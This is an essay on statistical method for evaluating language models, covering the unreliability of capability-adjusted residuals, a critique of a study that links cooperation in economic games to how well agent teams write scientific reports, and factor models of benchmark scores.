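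These figures don't show what role capability plays. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* notes that the same statistical test applies whether the control variable distorts the comparison, is a step on the causal path, or is a rival predictor. Choosing between these interpretations requires knowing more about the language models and the tests used to score them than the correlations show.

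### Residuals that are mostly error

Suppose a cooperation score has a variance of 100 units and a reliability of 0.90, so 10 of the units are random error. Suppose also that analysts measure capability perfectly and that it correlates at 0.93 with the cooperation score, the figure Zhu and colleagues reported for MMLU and bargaining. Capability then accounts for 86.5 units. Subtracting the prediction leaves 13.5 units, including all 10 units of error, so only 3.5 units are real differences between models. The reliability of the residual is therefore 3.5 / 13.5, or 0.26, compared with 0.90 for the original score.

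The general formula comes from the same accounting. Let cooperation (y) and capability (x) both have a variance of 1, reliabilities r_yy and r_xx, and a correlation of r_xy. The residual is y − r_xy x, and its variance is 1 − r_xy². If the errors in the two scores are independent, the error variance in the residual is (1 − r_yy) + r_xy²(1 − r_xx), because the analyst subtracts a multiple of the capability score and any error in that score comes with it. Taking the error variance away from the total and dividing by the total gives

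reliability of the residual = (r_yy − r_xy²(2 − r_xx)) / (1 − r_xy²).

The table below uses a cooperation test with a reliability of 0.90 throughout.

| Correlation between cooperation and capability | Residual reliability if capability is measured perfectly | Residual reliability if the capability measure has a reliability of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
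| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 0.93 | 0.26 | Not possible |

The last cell is empty because random error limits how strongly two scores can correlate. If both scores have a reliability of 0.90, their correlation can't exceed 0.90 except by chance. A correlation of 0.93 therefore means that the measures were fairly precise or that chance raised the correlation in that sample.

Psychologists have encountered this problem in real data. In *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, Khng and Lee (2014) gave teenagers in Singapore a version of the Stroop test in which they counted the symbols on a screen. Counting is harder when the symbols are misleading digits, such as three 2s, than when they are asterisks. To measure how well each person resisted the distraction, Khng and Lee predicted reaction times on the misleading trials from reaction times on easier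 ones and kept the residuals.

The reaction times had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93, but those on the misleading trials correlated at 0.92 and 0.89 with those on the two kinds of easier trial. The residuals had reliabilities of 0.05 and 0.25. When Khng and Lee divided each reaction time by the person's accuracy, the correlations fell to 0.71 and 0.66, and the residuals' reliabilities rose to 0.75 and 0.77.

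The usual alternative to a residual is a difference score, which tends to be less reliable. *Individual Differences in Holistic Processing Predict the Own-Race Advantage in Recognition Memory* compares the two for a test of whether people recognise faces as wholes or by their parts. Across two sets of faces, the reliabilities were 0.33 and 0.48 for residuals and 0.07 and 0.38 for difference scores.

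Low reliability makes a negative finding hard to interpret. A measure's correlation with anything else can't normally exceed the square root of its reliability, so a residual with a reliability of 0.26 can have a correlation of at most about 0.51 with another measure. If cooperation residuals fail to predict how well models work together, cooperation may not matter, or the residuals may be too unreliable to show that it does.

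### Capability that survives the adjustment

Error in the capability measure causes a different problem, because it makes the fitted line too flat. Suppose the true slope is 0.8 points of cooperation per point of capability, but the capability measure has a reliability of 0.8. The fitted slope will then be about 0.64. A model whose true capability is 20 points above the mean will on average score 16 points above the mean on cooperation, but the line will predict only 12.8. The other 3.2 points end up in the model's residual and look like cooperation. Weak models' residuals are correspondingly too low, so the residual ranking still favours capable models.

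Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the effect with simulated data. Ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools both rise on hot days and have no other connection. Over 120 simulated days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the analysis with heat ratings wrongly found a connection 92 per cent of the time.

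The same can happen with a fairly good capability measure. Suppose that cooperation and an outcome such as teamwork each have a correlation of 0.8 with general capability (g), and that nothing else links them. Their correlation with each other will be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Controlling for g itself would reduce this to zero. A capability measure with a reliability of 0.8 has a correlation of √0.8, or 0.89, with g, and therefore 0.72 with both cooperation and the outcome. Controlling for it leaves a partial correlation of

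(0.64 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.26.

An analyst could easily take this for evidence that cooperation predicts teamwork independently of capability.

Reliability here means the share of the measure's variance that reflects g, not how consistent the scores are from run to run. In the factor analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, g accounted for about 68 per cent of the variance in MMLU-Pro scores. Controlling for MMLU-Pro alone in the same example would leave a partial correlation of about 0.36.

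Westfall and Yarkoni emphasise that a larger sample makes this kind of false finding more likely. A partial correlation of 0.26 will usually not be statistically significant with 25 models, but it almost always will be with several hundred. More data reduce the random variation in the estimate, but the estimate converges on 0.26 rather than the true value of zero.

Showing that cooperation and capability each predict the outcome while controlling for the other doesn't help much either, because two imperfect measures of the same trait will often do so. Westfall and Yarkoni consider two measures of a trait that has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. If each measure has a reliability of 0.8, both will appear to contribute separately more than 65 per cent of the time in a sample of 300. A negotiation test that measured only general capability could therefore still improve a prediction of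 teamwork based on MMLU, just as a second capability exam would.

### Curves, ceilings and floors

Subtracting a straight-line prediction removes only the straight-line part of a score's relationship with capability. Suppose that five models with capability scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 reach 50, 70, 85, 95 and 100 per cent of the possible deals. Each 10-point rise in capability adds less than the one before because fewer missed deals remain. Capability fully determines the deal rate here, so no model is more cooperative than its capability implies.

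The best-fitting straight line through these points has a slope of 1.25 and predicts deal rates of 55, 67.5, 80, 92.5 and 105 per cent. The residuals are −5, +2.5, +5, +2.5 and −5. The strongest model closed every possible deal, but its residual ties for lowest because the line predicts a rate above 100 per cent. This problem can occur even when capability and the deal rate are highly correlated, as they are here (r = 0.97).

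At the bottom of the scale, the error can go the other way, because a deal rate can't fall below zero. If a line that fits the stronger models predicts −8 per cent for a model that closes no deals, that model's residual will be +8 percentage points.

A saturated capability measure produces false residuals too. If two strong models have the same MATH-500 score, the regression line predicts the same cooperation score for both. If one is more capable and negotiates better as a result, the whole difference in their cooperation scores will appear in the residuals.

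Whether a relationship is straight also depends on the capability scale. A cooperation score that rises in a straight line with a benchmark percentage will follow a curve against the Epoch Capabilities Index, because the index relates capability to benchmark percentages by an S-shaped curve. So two capability measures can rank the models in the same order and still yield different residuals.

The easiest way to check for a curved relationship is to plot the residuals against capability. In the example with the deal rates, the points form an arch instead of scattering evenly around zero. Adding the square of capability to the regression removes the arch, but it requires estimating one more value, which is hard to do reliably with only five or ten models. Replacing both scores with ranks works for any relationship that only rises, but it discards the distances between models. Analysts can also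 convert percentages to log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures. This stretches the ends of the scale, but scores of exactly 0 or 100 per cent need an adjustment.

### Reducing the errors

Combining several capability measures leaves less g in the residuals. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that k measures, each with a reliability of ρ, have a combined reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). Three benchmarks as good as MMLU-Pro would together have a reliability of about 0.86 as a measure of g, and the false partial correlation of 0.36 would fall to 0.19. The formula assumes that the benchmarks share nothing except g. Three mathematics exams would do worse, because their average would also reflect whatever is specific to mathematics.

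A latent-variable regression treats capability as an unobserved quantity, estimates it from what several measures have in common, and relates cooperation to that estimate in the same calculation. Khng and Lee tried this with the Stroop test, using blocks of trials as separate measures, to see whether people who resist distraction well are also quick to cancel a response when they hear a beep. Residuals based on the asterisk trials had correlations of −0.08 and −0.10 with cancelling speed. In the latent-variable model, the correlation was 0.17, still weak but in the expected direction.

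In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied latent regression to more than 4,000 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models on six benchmarks, none of which tests cooperation. They used the answers to individual questions to estimate general capability and what was specific to each benchmark, then related both to model size while allowing for differences in training and in who had submitted the model. On an index from 0 to 1 of how consistent the effect of size was, general capability scored 0.97. The corresponding figure for ordinary benchmark scores was 0.53, although Hardy and colleagues caution that the two aren't directly interchangeable.

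Their results also suggest that residuals are least reliable for the strongest models. When they ranked models by estimated general capability instead of leaderboard score, the order stayed broadly the same (rank correlation 0.86), but only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1 per cent remained in the top 1 per cent. They attribute the changes to noise in the leaderboard rather than to curvature. Using the leaderboard score to measure capability would therefore produce some of the largest errors for the models that most interest buyers and regulators.

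Many cooperation studies have only one capability measure, which isn't enough to estimate how reliably it measures g. In that case, Westfall and Yarkoni recommend assuming a range of reliabilities and reporting how the conclusion changes. In the example where the true link is zero, assuming the correct reliability of 0.8 brings the partial correlation to zero. Assuming 0.9 leaves it at 0.16, and assuming 0.7 turns it into −0.34. A finding deserves less weight if it holds only when the analyst assumes an implausibly reliable capability measure.

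These corrections require a lot of data. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a case in which the control variable is closely related to both the predictor and the outcome. In that case, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3, a study needs about 80 observations if the control variable is measured without error, 180 if its reliability is 0.8, and 1,200 if its reliability is 0.4. Affonso's table has only 25 models and Zhu and colleagues' main experiment has nine, so assuming a range of reliabilities is more realistic than fitting a full latent-variable model.

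Running the same models more often is much easier. In the case with a correlation of 0.93, the residual contained 3.5 units of real differences and 10 units of error. Doubling the number of independent trials halves the error and raises the residual's reliability from 0.26 to 0.41. Reaching 0.80 would take more than eleven times as many trials, which may be affordable for a short game but not for a long negotiation between expensive models. The extra runs should also vary the wording and the order of the options.

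Researchers who publish residuals should report how reliable the residuals are. Reporting only the reliability of the cooperation test isn't enough, as Khng and Lee's reaction times show. To estimate the residuals' reliability, researchers can split each model's trials into two halves, compute the residuals separately in each half, and correlate the two sets across models. The Spearman–Brown formula then converts that correlation into the reliability for the full set of trials. Each half needs its own run of the capability test, because any error in a shared capability score would enter both sets of residuals and inflate the correlation between them.

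## A test of whether game behaviour predicts teamwork beyond capability

Controlling for general capability is worthwhile if the remaining differences in cooperation predict something useful. Kumar and colleagues tested this by measuring how language models behaved in six economic games, then having the same models work in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports. The latest version of their paper covers 41 open-weight models, up from 35 in the first version. The 41 models come from 12 families and have 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative disposition is a distinct property of language models, "not reducible to general ability".

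### The six games

By default, each game had ten players in two groups of five, and each model played it 50 times. In the weakest-link game, players choose an effort from 0 to 10. Each receives twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus its own effort. If everyone chooses 10, everyone earns 10, but if one player chooses 0 instead, the others each lose 10.

In the common-pool game, each player can take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. Whatever remains triples and is split equally among the ten players, so they finish with 30 tokens each if nobody takes any and 10 each if everyone takes the maximum. A second version lets players pay to fine members of their own group.

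In the collective-risk game, the players have ten rounds to contribute a total of 100 tokens. If they fall short, there is a 50 per cent chance that they all lose their savings. In the public goods game, each player divides 10 tokens between a private share, a pool for their own group and a pool for everyone.

The O-ring game is named after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Ten players are split into two groups, and each player withdraws up to 10 units from a shared stock, at a cost to itself, to use for production. A group's output depends on the product of its members' withdrawals, so it is zero if any member withdraws nothing. All ten players earn a reward only if both groups produce enough.

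Kumar and colleagues reduce a model's behaviour in each game to one average, such as its average effort or withdrawal, and call the six averages the model's cooperative profile. Some of these averages measure cooperation imperfectly. For example, the public goods average counts only what a model gives to its own group, so a model that gave everything to the pool for all ten players would score zero.

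High averages can also reflect confusion, since some small models seem to choose high numbers whatever the rules are. In the first version, small models such as Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 4B took nearly the maximum from the common pool, which is selfish, and chose nearly the maximum effort in the weakest-link game, which is cooperative. They also gave about 9 tokens per round in the collective-risk game, where one token each would have been enough.

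### Size and family

Kumar and colleagues compared the games by scoring behaviour from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the outcome that purely self-interested players would reach. In the first version, a tenfold increase in parameter count moved models 0.051 closer to the group's best outcome. They call size the dominant predictor, but their table shows larger differences between model families. After adjusting for size, OLMo models were 0.129 closer to the group's best outcome than the average family, and GPT-OSS and Nemotron models were 0.049 further away. By the same regression, a GPT-OSS or Nemotron model would need about 3,000 times as many parameters to close the 0.178 gap with OLMo.

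Behaviour in the games therefore depends on much more than model size. This is the best evidence in the data for a separate cooperative disposition, but model families also differ in training data and methods, which can affect both capability and disposition.

In the first version, reasoning models were also 0.029 further from the group's best outcome than other models, with a very narrow margin of error. This gap is gone in the latest version, possibly because its regression on game behaviour includes a term for each model as well as each family. Such terms stop the analysis from treating thousands of games by one model as thousands of separate pieces of evidence.

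### Writing reports on a shared budget

The language models then worked on four scientific tasks with artificial data, so that the correct findings were known. They tracked interacting animal populations, looked for anomalies in sensor readings, searched for biological markers that predict how patients respond to treatment, and mapped the concentration of a resource across an area. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence. The first prepared the data, the second built statistical models, the third evaluated them, and the last wrote the report. Agents could exchange files and messages and ask an earlier team to redo its work, and all but the writing team could run code.

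All four teams shared one budget of between $0.50 and $10, which paid for the text they read and produced. The instructions told agents to finish immediately once 15 per cent of the budget remained. Depending on the condition, agents could see the whole budget, only their own team's spending, or neither.

GPT-5.4-mini rated each report on a five-point scale for accuracy, quality and completeness, and the analysis uses these ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. Accuracy means finding the real patterns in the data. Quality covers sound methods, specific numbers and statistical tests, and completeness covers the seven expected sections. Two human experts also rated 50 reports, and the automatic ratings differed from theirs by an average of 0.68 to 0.82 points on the five-point scale.

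The analysis has 3,473 rows, each for one model under one combination of task, budget and other conditions. The number of rows per model ranges from 6 for Gemma 4 31B to 179 for a small Granite reasoning model. Six Granite models supply about a quarter of the rows, while the six models with the highest MMLU-Pro scores supply about 3 per cent, so the results mostly describe the weaker models.

The science tasks may also require little of the restraint that the common-pool games measure. The agents had no private payoff, so none could gain by letting the others do the work. The shared budget was meant to create a conflict over resources, but a model with the median token use would spend only about 15 cents per run, far below the smallest budget. A few newer models were much more expensive, with Qwen3.6 35B averaging about 79 cents, but they account for few rows. In the first version, a larger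 budget had no clear effect on any of the three outcomes.

### The two-level model

A model's average in a game is a noisy estimate, because another 50 simulations would give a slightly different result. The first level of the statistical model allows for this. For language model i in game g, it assumes

observed average_ig ~ Normal(θ_ig, SE_ig²).

Here θ_ig is the model's true but unobserved average, which Kumar and colleagues call its latent disposition, and SE_ig is the standard error of the observed average. Each game's θ values have their own mean and spread, and the analysis pulls noisy averages towards that mean.

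The adjustment is usually small. In the first version, the standardised scores had standard errors from 0.001 to 0.35. If the true dispositions have a standard deviation of 1, even a score with a standard error of 0.35 keeps 1 / (1 + 0.35²), or 89 per cent, of its distance from the mean.

The second level predicts the rating y of model i's reports in condition k:

y_ik ~ Normal(α + β·θ_i + γ·x_k + δ·b_i, τ²).

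The β are the coefficients on the six game dispositions. The task, budget and other conditions are in x_k, and b_i contains five controls for the language model: its scores on IFEval, MMLU-Pro and MATH-500, the logarithm of its size, and an indicator for reasoning models. IFEval tests how reliably a model follows precise instructions. The last term, τ, is the standard deviation of what the equation leaves unexplained.

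The software fits both levels together, so the science ratings also influence the estimates of θ. This is somewhat circular, because the analysis can shift a noisy game score towards the value that best fits the reports the score is supposed to predict. The latest version includes a second fit that cuts this feedback. But that fit can't rule out another cause of good teamwork, since the dispositions still vary only between language models.

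Unlike the newer regression on game behaviour, the outcome equation has no term for individual models or families. It therefore treats roughly 85 rows from the same model as independent after accounting for the predictors, which makes the margins of error too narrow. It also uses eleven predictors, six game scores and five controls, to explain differences among only 41 models. Eleven columns of random numbers would be expected to explain about 28 per cent (11/40) of the variance in 41 model averages.

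### What the coefficients mean

The table compares some coefficients from the two versions. Each coefficient is the difference in a report's rating associated with a game score one standard deviation higher, holding the other predictors constant.

| Game score | Outcome | First version (34 models in this analysis) | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-ring withdrawal | Accuracy | −0.008 | −0.023 |
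| O-ring withdrawal | Quality | −0.146 | −0.162 |
| O-ring withdrawal | Completeness | −0.216 | −0.232 |
| Weakest-link effort | Accuracy | +0.048 | +0.019 |
| Weakest-link effort | Quality | +0.091 | Negative |
| Weakest-link effort | Completeness | +0.150 | Negative |
| Common-pool extraction | Quality | +0.827 | +0.651 |
| Common-pool extraction with fines | Quality | −0.632 | −0.520 |

The O-ring result is the most stable. In this game, "withdrawal" means taking material from the stock and using it productively, so a disengaged player withdraws nothing. Kumar and colleagues instead take the result to mean that models which withdraw from joint work make worse teammates.

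Players can also withdraw too much. If all ten withdraw 6 units, each group produces 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵, or about 54, just above the required 50. Each player's net gain is 14, the reward of 20 minus the 6 withdrawn. If they all withdraw 5, output falls to 23 and everyone loses 5. If they all withdraw 10, the groups succeed but each player gains only 10.

The best common choice is therefore 6. Among models that usually withdraw more than that, a negative coefficient could mean that restraint in the game goes with better reports. Among those that withdraw less, it would mean that models that contribute too little write better reports. A straight-line coefficient can't distinguish these cases. A negative coefficient might also arise because weaker models tend to choose high numbers, in which case it would reflect capability.

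The result for weakest-link effort is less stable. In the first version, effort predicted better reports on all three measures. In the latest version, the coefficient is positive only for accuracy, although the abstract still links good coordination to better results on all three. The newer analysis adds models, conditions and a control for MATH-500, any of which could have caused the change. If a cooperative disposition were driving the original result, that result should not have depended so heavily on the choice of models and controls.

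### Suppression

The capability controls also have surprising coefficients. In the first version, a higher MMLU-Pro score predicted reports of lower quality (−0.122) and completeness (−0.225). Taken literally, this would mean that teams of more knowledgeable models write worse reports. The coefficient for accuracy was close to zero. In the latest version, the table gives it as +0.014, but the text describes it differently.

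Kumar and colleagues attribute them to suppression, in which one predictor changes the apparent effect of another because the two are correlated. Suppose that y is report quality, predictor 1 is IFEval and predictor 2 is MMLU-Pro, all standardised. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* gives the coefficient for predictor 2 as

β₂ = (r_y2 − r_12 r_y1) / (1 − r_12²).

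If quality correlates at 0.3 with MMLU-Pro and 0.6 with IFEval, and the two benchmarks correlate at 0.7 with each other, the coefficient for MMLU-Pro is (0.3 − 0.42) / 0.51, or −0.24. Models with higher MMLU-Pro scores write better reports in this example, but worse ones when compared only with models that follow instructions equally well. *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* calls this negative suppression, because the coefficient has the opposite sign to the simple correlation.

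Readers would need the simple correlation between MMLU-Pro and report quality to tell whether this happened here. The only correlation between benchmarks in the paper is between MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which Kumar and colleagues considered as a control.

Suppression can also affect the coefficients of the game scores. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* explains that, with standardised variables, the coefficient of a lone predictor equals its correlation with the outcome, but adding a second predictor can change it in either direction. If a game score is uncorrelated with report quality and capability correlates at 0.5 with both, controlling for capability gives the game score a coefficient of (0 − 0.25) / 0.75, or −0.33. An association may therefore appear only after controlling for capability. This can be a real finding if capability was hiding the effect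 of disposition, but it depends entirely on having the right controls, so readers should see the coefficients with and without them.

### Two nearly identical games

The two common-pool games have the largest coefficients for quality, with opposite signs. Taken separately, they would mean that models which take more from the pool write much better reports, and that models which take more when they risk a fine write much worse ones. A coefficient of 0.651 is very large, since the quality scale runs from 0 to 1.

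The games are nearly the same, so models that take a lot in one probably take a lot in the other. When two predictors are highly correlated (collinear), a regression has little information to separate their effects. It can give one a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one, and the two effects mostly cancel out. Here, a model one standard deviation above average in both games has a predicted quality only 0.131 higher.

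The coefficients suggest that the two scores are strongly correlated. If the scores were uncorrelated, their combined contribution to predicted quality would have a standard deviation of about 0.83, but ratings between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. To produce a more plausible standard deviation of 0.2, the scores would have to correlate at about 0.97, unless other predictors cancelled some of their effect. A correlation that high makes each coefficient's standard error about four times as large as it would be with uncorrelated scores.

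Kumar and colleagues offer a more interesting interpretation, that the important trait is how a model responds to the possibility of punishment. The arithmetic allows this. If A is extraction without fines and B is extraction with them, then

0.651A − 0.520B = 0.131A + 0.520(A − B).

Predicted quality therefore rises mainly with A − B, the amount by which a model reduces its extraction, relative to other models, when fines become possible. But a difference between two highly correlated scores is usually unreliable, and the games may have differed in more than the fines. In the prompt printed in the first version, ten players share the remaining pool in the ordinary game and eight in the game with fines. If the models received that prompt, some of the difference in behaviour could be because each token left in the pool would return 0.375 to every player in the game with fines, instead of 0.3.

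### Is disposition separate from capability?

Kumar and colleagues are more cautious in the main text than the claim about general ability suggests. They acknowledge that greater capability could improve both game behaviour and scientific reports, and they describe their results as predictive associations, not causal effects. The associations would show a separate disposition only if the controls captured capability well.

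The analysis models error in the game scores but treats the benchmark scores as exact. Westfall and Yarkoni's warning about unreliable controls therefore applies, and some of the benchmark scores look doubtful. On MATH-500, Qwen3.5 9B scored 51.2 per cent, while Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller and older model, scored 55.2 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3.5 9B scored 82.5 per cent and Qwen3 0.6B scored 24.7 per cent. The low mathematics score may reflect how the test was run, since Kumar and colleagues had to score 25 of the 41 models themselves. Across all 41 models, the published MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro scores correlate at only 0.56.

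Reasoning models create another problem because the analysis gives a model the same MMLU-Pro score whether it runs with or without reasoning. Qwen3 8B is assigned 56.7 per cent in both modes, but on GPQA Diamond it scores 39.3 per cent without reasoning and 62.0 per cent with it. The indicator for reasoning models makes the same adjustment for every pair, although the gain on GPQA Diamond ranges from 9 to 23 points among the Qwen3 models alone.

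GPQA Diamond would have captured some of this variation. Kumar and colleagues dropped it because of its 0.87 correlation with MMLU-Pro, but MMLU-Pro still leaves 24 per cent of the variance in GPQA Diamond unexplained. In the factor analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, GPQA Diamond also tracked general capability more closely than MMLU-Pro. Collinearity makes it hard to interpret two controls separately, but that matters little when their only purpose is to remove as much of g as possible.

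Changing the prompts provides evidence that doesn't depend on comparing different models. Prompts that encouraged agents to consider the other players' thoughts moved play 0.038 closer to the group's best outcome in the first version. Similar prompts in the science tasks brought no clear improvement in accuracy or quality, and in 1,159 runs matched on all other conditions, they made no significant difference to how teams passed files to one another. If cooperation in the games and good teamwork had a common cause, we might expect a prompt that increased one to improve the other. But the effect in the games was small, so a similarly small effect on the reports would have been easy to miss.

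Kumar and colleagues also checked whether models that cooperated more in the games used more cooperative language with their teammates. They found no significant relationship in any of nine categories of wording after correcting for multiple comparisons. This result is only weak evidence against a shared disposition, because agents can cooperate without talking about it.

The games could still be useful for screening. About 20 simulations give a fairly stable estimate of how a model plays, at a small fraction of the cost of the science tasks. A company choosing a model for a team can use a good predictor without knowing why it works. To be useful for this, the games should predict the reports of models left out of the analysis, and do so better than IFEval and other existing benchmark scores.

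## Bifactor and higher-order models of benchmark scores

Kumar and colleagues entered six game scores into their regression separately, and two nearly identical games had large effects in opposite directions. A factor model avoids this by estimating what several cooperation games have in common. It also estimates general capability (g) from the same table of scores, so the analyst doesn't have to pick one benchmark to represent it. Psychologists developed two such models, the bifactor model and the higher-order model, for human ability tests. Researchers have since fitted both to large tables of language-model benchmark scores, but apparently not to cooperation scores.

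### The two models as equations

Suppose that language model i takes test j, which belongs to group k of similar tests. If all scores are standardised, the bifactor model is

y_ij = a_j g_i + b_j s_ik + e_ij.

g_i is language model i's general capability, and s_ik is its position on the group factor, which is what the tests in group k share beyond g. e_ij contains measurement error and anything specific to test j. The loadings a_j and b_j are how strongly test j is related to the general factor and its group factor, respectively. A test that belongs to no group has a b_j of zero.

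All the factors have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated. The analyst imposes these conditions, so the cooperation factor's lack of correlation with g is an assumption, not a finding. Under these conditions, g accounts for a share a_j² of test j's variance, the group factor accounts for b_j², and e accounts for the rest. The correlation between two tests is a₁a₂ + b₁b₂ if they are in the same group and a₁a₂ if they are in different groups.

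The higher-order model has two equations:

y_ij = λ_j f_ik + e_ij

f_ik = γ_k g_i + d_ik.

The narrower factor f_ik represents a whole ability, such as cooperation, including the part that comes from general capability, g. Its loading on g is γ_k, and the part that g doesn't predict is d_ik, which has variance 1 − γ_k². General capability affects a test score only through the narrower factor.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the test a loading of λ_jγ_k on g. If we rescale d, the remaining part of the narrower factor, to a variance of 1, the test's loading on it is λ_j√(1 − γ_k²). This is the Schmid–Leiman transformation, which turns any higher-order model into a bifactor model with the restriction that every test in a group has the same ratio of g loading to group-factor loading, γ_k/√(1 − γ_k²). An ordinary bifactor model lets this ratio vary from test to test.

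The restriction is hard to justify for cooperation tests. Negotiation depends heavily on general capability, whereas contributions in a public goods game may have a weak or negative relationship with it. Suppose that a negotiation test loads 0.7 on g and 0.4 on a cooperation factor, and that a public goods game loads −0.2 and 0.5. Their correlation is −0.14 + 0.20, or 0.06, so the two tests look almost unrelated even though they share a cooperation factor. A bifactor model can represent this pattern. A higher-order model can't, because it requires the ratio of the g loading to the cooperation loading to be the same for both tests, and here the ratios are 1.75 and −0.4.

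### An example with six tests

In a simple example, three general tests each load 0.9 on g, and three cooperation games each load 0.7 on g and 0.4 on a cooperation factor. If the games shared only g, they would correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The cooperation factor adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they correlate at 0.65. Each game correlates with each general test at 0.63.

Many studies would add up the three games and call the total a cooperation score. The variance of that total has three parts.

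| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | (3 × 0.7)² | 4.41 | 64% |
| Cooperation factor | (3 × 0.4)² | 1.44 | 21% |
| Error and test-specific variance | 3 × 0.35 | 1.05 | 15% |

The first share, omega hierarchical, is the square of the summed loadings on g divided by the variance of the summed score. Factors the games share account for 85 per cent of the variance in their total score, so the games are a consistent set, but three quarters of that shared variance comes from general capability.

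Omega hierarchical depends on which tests go into the sum. For all six tests it is 0.88, and the cooperation factor's share falls to 6 per cent. A high value for a broad set of tests therefore doesn't mean that the cooperation games in the set measure only g.

Even with all six scores, it would be hard to say how cooperative a particular language model is. The best possible estimate of its position on the cooperation factor would capture only 51 per cent of the factor's variance. Removing g makes the estimate unreliable, as it does with regression residuals.

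The higher-order version of the example puts a narrower factor between g and the games. The games load √0.65, or 0.81, on that factor, which in turn loads 0.87 on g. Because the three games have identical loadings, they satisfy the higher-order model's restriction, and both versions reproduce the correlations exactly. Two analysts could therefore analyze the same data correctly and report different cooperation factors, one uncorrelated with g and the other correlated with it at 0.87.

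The data also don't determine which tests are the general ones. Suppose the games load 0.81 on a general factor and have no group factor, while the general tests load 0.78 on it and 0.45 on their own group factor. This model implies exactly the same correlations as the first version, so the two fit equally well. An analyst who calls the first version correct is relying on what they know about the tests' content and on their decision to define general capability by mathematics and knowledge tests.

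### Three tests per group, and negative variances

A group factor needs about three tests because, with fewer, the correlations don't determine its loadings. With one cooperation game, an analyst can't separate a cooperation factor from the game's own peculiarities. With two, the part of their correlation that g doesn't explain gives only the product of their group loadings. If that part is 0.16, the loadings could both be 0.4, or they could be 0.8 and 0.2.

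Three games have three leftover correlations, which is just enough to find three loadings. For the first game,

b₁² = (leftover₁₂ × leftover₁₃) / leftover₂₃.

In the example, this is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.16, so b₁ is 0.4. Similarly, a full higher-order model needs at least three narrower factors to estimate how strongly each depends on g.

Three tests are enough only if the correlations are estimated precisely. If chance lowered the correlation between the second and third games from 0.65 to 0.53, the leftover would fall from 0.16 to 0.04 and b₁² would rise to 0.64. Adding the 0.49 from g, the model would explain 113 per cent of the first game's variance, leaving e with an impossible estimated variance of −0.13. In a sample of 25 language models, a correlation of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.12, so a shift of this size would not be unusual.

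A variance can't be negative, so a negative estimate of a score's residual variance means the model attributes more variance to the factors than the score has. This may be due to chance in a small sample, especially if the estimate is close to zero. Otherwise the model's structure is probably wrong, because it groups tests that don't belong together or includes a factor the data don't support. Software can force the estimate to zero, but this only hides the problem.

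Large samples can produce negative variance estimates too. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) reports one from an analysis of 3,792 language models on the six benchmarks in the first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. ARC, a set of school science questions, loaded 0.997 on the single general factor, so the factor was almost the same as the ARC score, and less than 1 per cent of ARC's variance was left for anything else. When Federiakin allowed ARC to share variance with WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous references in sentences, beyond what the general factor explained, the estimate of ARC's remaining variance fell below zero.

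The shared term in that analysis is a correlated residual, which lets the e terms of two tests correlate. Analysts often use one when they have only two similar tests, too few to estimate a group factor. It shows that the tests share something, but it gives no loadings and no separate score for each language model.

### One general factor across 591 language models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023; published in *Intelligence* in 2024) is an early study that fitted both bifactor and higher-order models to language-model scores. Ilić and Gignac downloaded results for 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, many of them slight variations on one another. They removed near-copies, models no longer on the site, and models with similar names and the same parameter count, which left 591. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415, with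 less strict filtering, gave much the same results.

One study sorted twelve tests into four groups taken from a theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in studies of people.

The higher-order model failed because it gave negative variances for two of the four narrower factors. These were statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The published correlations suggest that the factors, which were based on categories designed for people, didn't match how these scores varied together. The three fluid-reasoning tests had an average correlation of 0.55 with one another but 0.74 with the subject-knowledge tests. One of the fluid-reasoning tests, HellaSwag, which involves choosing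 the most plausible continuation of a short scene, correlated at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which was in the reading group.

Ilić and Gignac then used a bifactor model with a general factor for all twelve tests, one group factor for knowledge and reading, and correlated residuals for three pairs of similar tests. They had specified two of these pairs because of their very high correlations, and added the third based on the software's diagnostics. This model fitted well by most criteria. The tests loaded between 0.64 and 0.96 on the general factor, which explained 65.6 per cent of the variance. Loadings on the group factor averaged 0.50.

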